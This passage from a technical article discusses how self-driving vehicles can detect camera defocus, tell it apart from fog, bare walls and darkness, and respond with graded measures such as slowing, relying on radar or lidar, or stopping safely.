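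That result shows that a monitor can recognise blur correctly and still give a useless warning. Defocus could still be harmful, since a lasting focus fault may be stronger than the simulated one or affect smaller objects. A manufacturer should set the alarm at the point where its own detector starts to miss objects that matter.

### Telling defocus from fog, walls and darkness

Small error rates become a serious problem in continuous use. A blur detector that is wrong on 1% of frames would raise 18 false alarms a minute at 30 frames per second. Waiting for several blurred frames in a row helps only somewhat, because a camera on a car parked in front of a bare wall records the same wall in every frame, and the detector can mistake its lack of detail for blur each time.

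**Comparing regions** helps when blur affects only part of the picture, as with a small attack lens or a drop of water. It can also distinguish fog from some focus errors. Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects most, while a sensor too far forward blurs near objects most. A sensor too far back blurs distant objects most, which can look like fog, so in that case the program has to compare the width of edges instead of their contrast. The program should give no reading for regions without usable edges, because counting them as blurred would make it report a fault whenever it saw a bare wall.

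**Comparing frames** means checking the current frame against earlier ones from the same camera. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) tests this on surveillance cameras. The program's reference is the brightness and texture of recent frames, using only those it has accepted as clean. It reports a covered lens when texture falls below 45% of the reference and average brightness also changes by a certain amount. It raised no false alarms in 9.09 camera-hours of footage without tampering, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be one every three hours.

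The same rule makes the program miss most defocus, because blur spreads light without removing much of it and so hardly changes the average brightness. Ma and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. A reference made from recent frames can also miss focus that drifts over months in a car camera, because each day's pictures look almost like the previous day's and the reference drifts with them. The monitor should therefore keep a fixed reference from the factory or the last calibration.

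To detect slow drift, the monitor could also collect edge measurements over a longer period, such as a week, discard those from dark or noisy frames, and compare only the sharpest with the reference. This helps distinguish a focus fault, which persists, from temporary conditions such as fog or a wall in view. Recording the camera's temperature would show whether sharpness changes with heat.

**Comparing cameras** with overlapping views helps locate a fault, because fog or a wall in the shared view appears in both images. If only one image loses sharpness, the fault is probably in that camera or the glass in front of it. But cameras of the same design may drift out of focus together on a hot day. The comparison also needs objects at several distances, as in the stereo test.

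The table summarises the differences. It assumes that the program measures edge width separately from contrast.

| Cause | Edges | Over time | Second camera with the same view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus drift | Wider | Persists, may vary with temperature | Usually sharp, unless it has drifted too |
| Fog | Fainter, but not much wider | Clears | Also affected |
| Bare wall | None to measure | Ends when the view changes | Also affected |
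| Night | Noisy, perhaps smeared by motion | Ends in good light | Also affected |
| Added lens | Wider inside the lens area | Starts suddenly | Sharp |

### What the vehicle should do

A warning is useful only if the vehicle can respond suitably, and Aher suggests a graded response. A moderately low health score could lead to a longer following distance, less automation or a check against other sensors. If the score is critical, the vehicle could ask the driver to take over or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. The thresholds would differ between a motorway system and a parking aid.

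The mildest response is to trust the camera's detections of distant objects less. *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection* supports this, since it found that blur disproportionately harms the detection of small objects. But lowering the confidence of distant detections doesn't address the main danger, a pedestrian the detector misses. The software should instead stop treating an empty result as a clear road. If recall is reliable only up to 40 m, it should treat everything beyond 40 m as unknown.

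That limit determines a safe speed. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², a car can stop within 60 m from about 77 km/h and within 40 m from about 60 km/h. Slowing down is a good response to moderate blur because a false alarm delays the trip only slightly. However, this response works only if the manufacturer has measured how detection range shrinks with blur, and slowing sharply on a motorway could surprise the drivers behind.

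Radar and lidar aren't affected by the camera's focus, but whether relying on them more helps depends on how the software combines the sensors. The camera's error still affects the result if the software relies mainly on the image or discards radar points that don't match it, as some models in the 2026 camera-radar tests did. Zhou and colleagues warn that a fused distance can also lose accuracy if it includes an estimate from a single camera.

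A safer design lets radar or lidar trigger braking without confirmation from the camera, and gives the camera's data less weight when the monitor detects blur. These sensors can't fully replace the camera, since radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that good fusion can also hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may drive normally on lidar while its camera gets worse, and the fault becomes apparent only when the lidar also fails. The fusion software therefore needs a separate fault monitor. The same study provides a toolkit for testing one, with 94 simulated faults for cameras, lidar and radar. The toolkit labels each frame with the type and severity of the fault, so a tester can check whether the monitor identifies the right sensor.

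Stopping is the strongest response. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a car which detects blur should alert the driver and cease operation until someone has inspected the camera. This is reasonable for a parked car that finds a lens in front of its camera, or for a slow warehouse robot that can halt almost anywhere. On a motorway, stopping in a lane because of fog or a bare tunnel wall could itself cause an accident. There, the car should slow down, hand over to the driver if there is one, and stop only where it is safe. If focus drifts slowly and detection still works, the car only needs a workshop visit before the next hot summer.
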